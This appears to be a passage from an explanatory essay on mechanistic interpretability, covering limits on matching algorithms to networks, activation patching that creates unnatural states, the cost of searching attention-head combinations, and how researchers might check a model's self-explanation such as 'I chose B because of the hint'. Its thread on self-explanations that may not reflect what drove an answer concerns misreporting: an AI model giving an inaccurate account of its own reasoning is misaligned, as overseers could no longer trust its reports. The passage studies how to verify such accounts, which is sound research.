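Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found the same problem in small networks trained on logical functions. When they listed all the candidate explanations, several circuits could reproduce a network's behaviour and several algorithms could match its activations. Sutter and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that under certain assumptions any network can be matched to any algorithm if there is no limit on how complicated the matching can be. In one experiment, they perfectly matched an algorithm to language models with random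 weights, which could not do the task.

Researchers have to limit how complicated the matching between an explanation and the network's internals can be, and the right limit is a matter of judgment. They can also choose the matching in advance and check it on new prompts, which makes it harder to fit an explanation to a network that doesn't work that way.

### Unnatural states and too many combinations

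Patching can put a network into a state that no prompt would produce. In circuit 2, the test that identifies the hint as the cause switches off both routes, even though one of them always runs when the prompt contains the figures. If the answer changes in such a state, the change may result from damage to the network rather than the loss of the information being tested.

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports the argument that replacing activations with zero or their average takes them too far from values the model could really have. Mueller gives the example of two neurons whose joint values always lie on a circle, so their average, the centre of the circle, never occurs. Copying a value from another run avoids this, but *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that the copied value may not fit its new context. It recommends patching unrelated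 activations as a control and checking that the results hold for other prompts.

The number of combinations is another obstacle. An exhaustive search for actual causes among the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small would involve up to 3¹⁴⁴ combinations, or about 5 × 10⁶⁸, and current models are far larger. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) faces a similar problem when testing which parts of a network can be removed without changing its output. It tests some random combinations and others chosen by an algorithm that looks for the most damaging ones.

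Vaidyanathan and colleagues instead train an algorithm to find sets of heads that have a large effect when patched together. On Llama-3.1-8B, this took 14 to 16 minutes for the slowest task, compared with 97 minutes for patching every head separately. But the result ranks heads for a whole task, so it doesn't show which heads produced the answer to a particular prompt.

Lindsey reports that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has been difficult to produce, and that Anthropic's interpretability team is turning to safety work that could produce results within 18 months. Checking one self-explanation requires much less. To test "I chose B because of the hint", researchers need to find the activations that carry the hint and those that carry the calculation, then change each set while holding the other fixed. But to confirm that nothing else contributed to the answer, they would need something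 close to a complete account.
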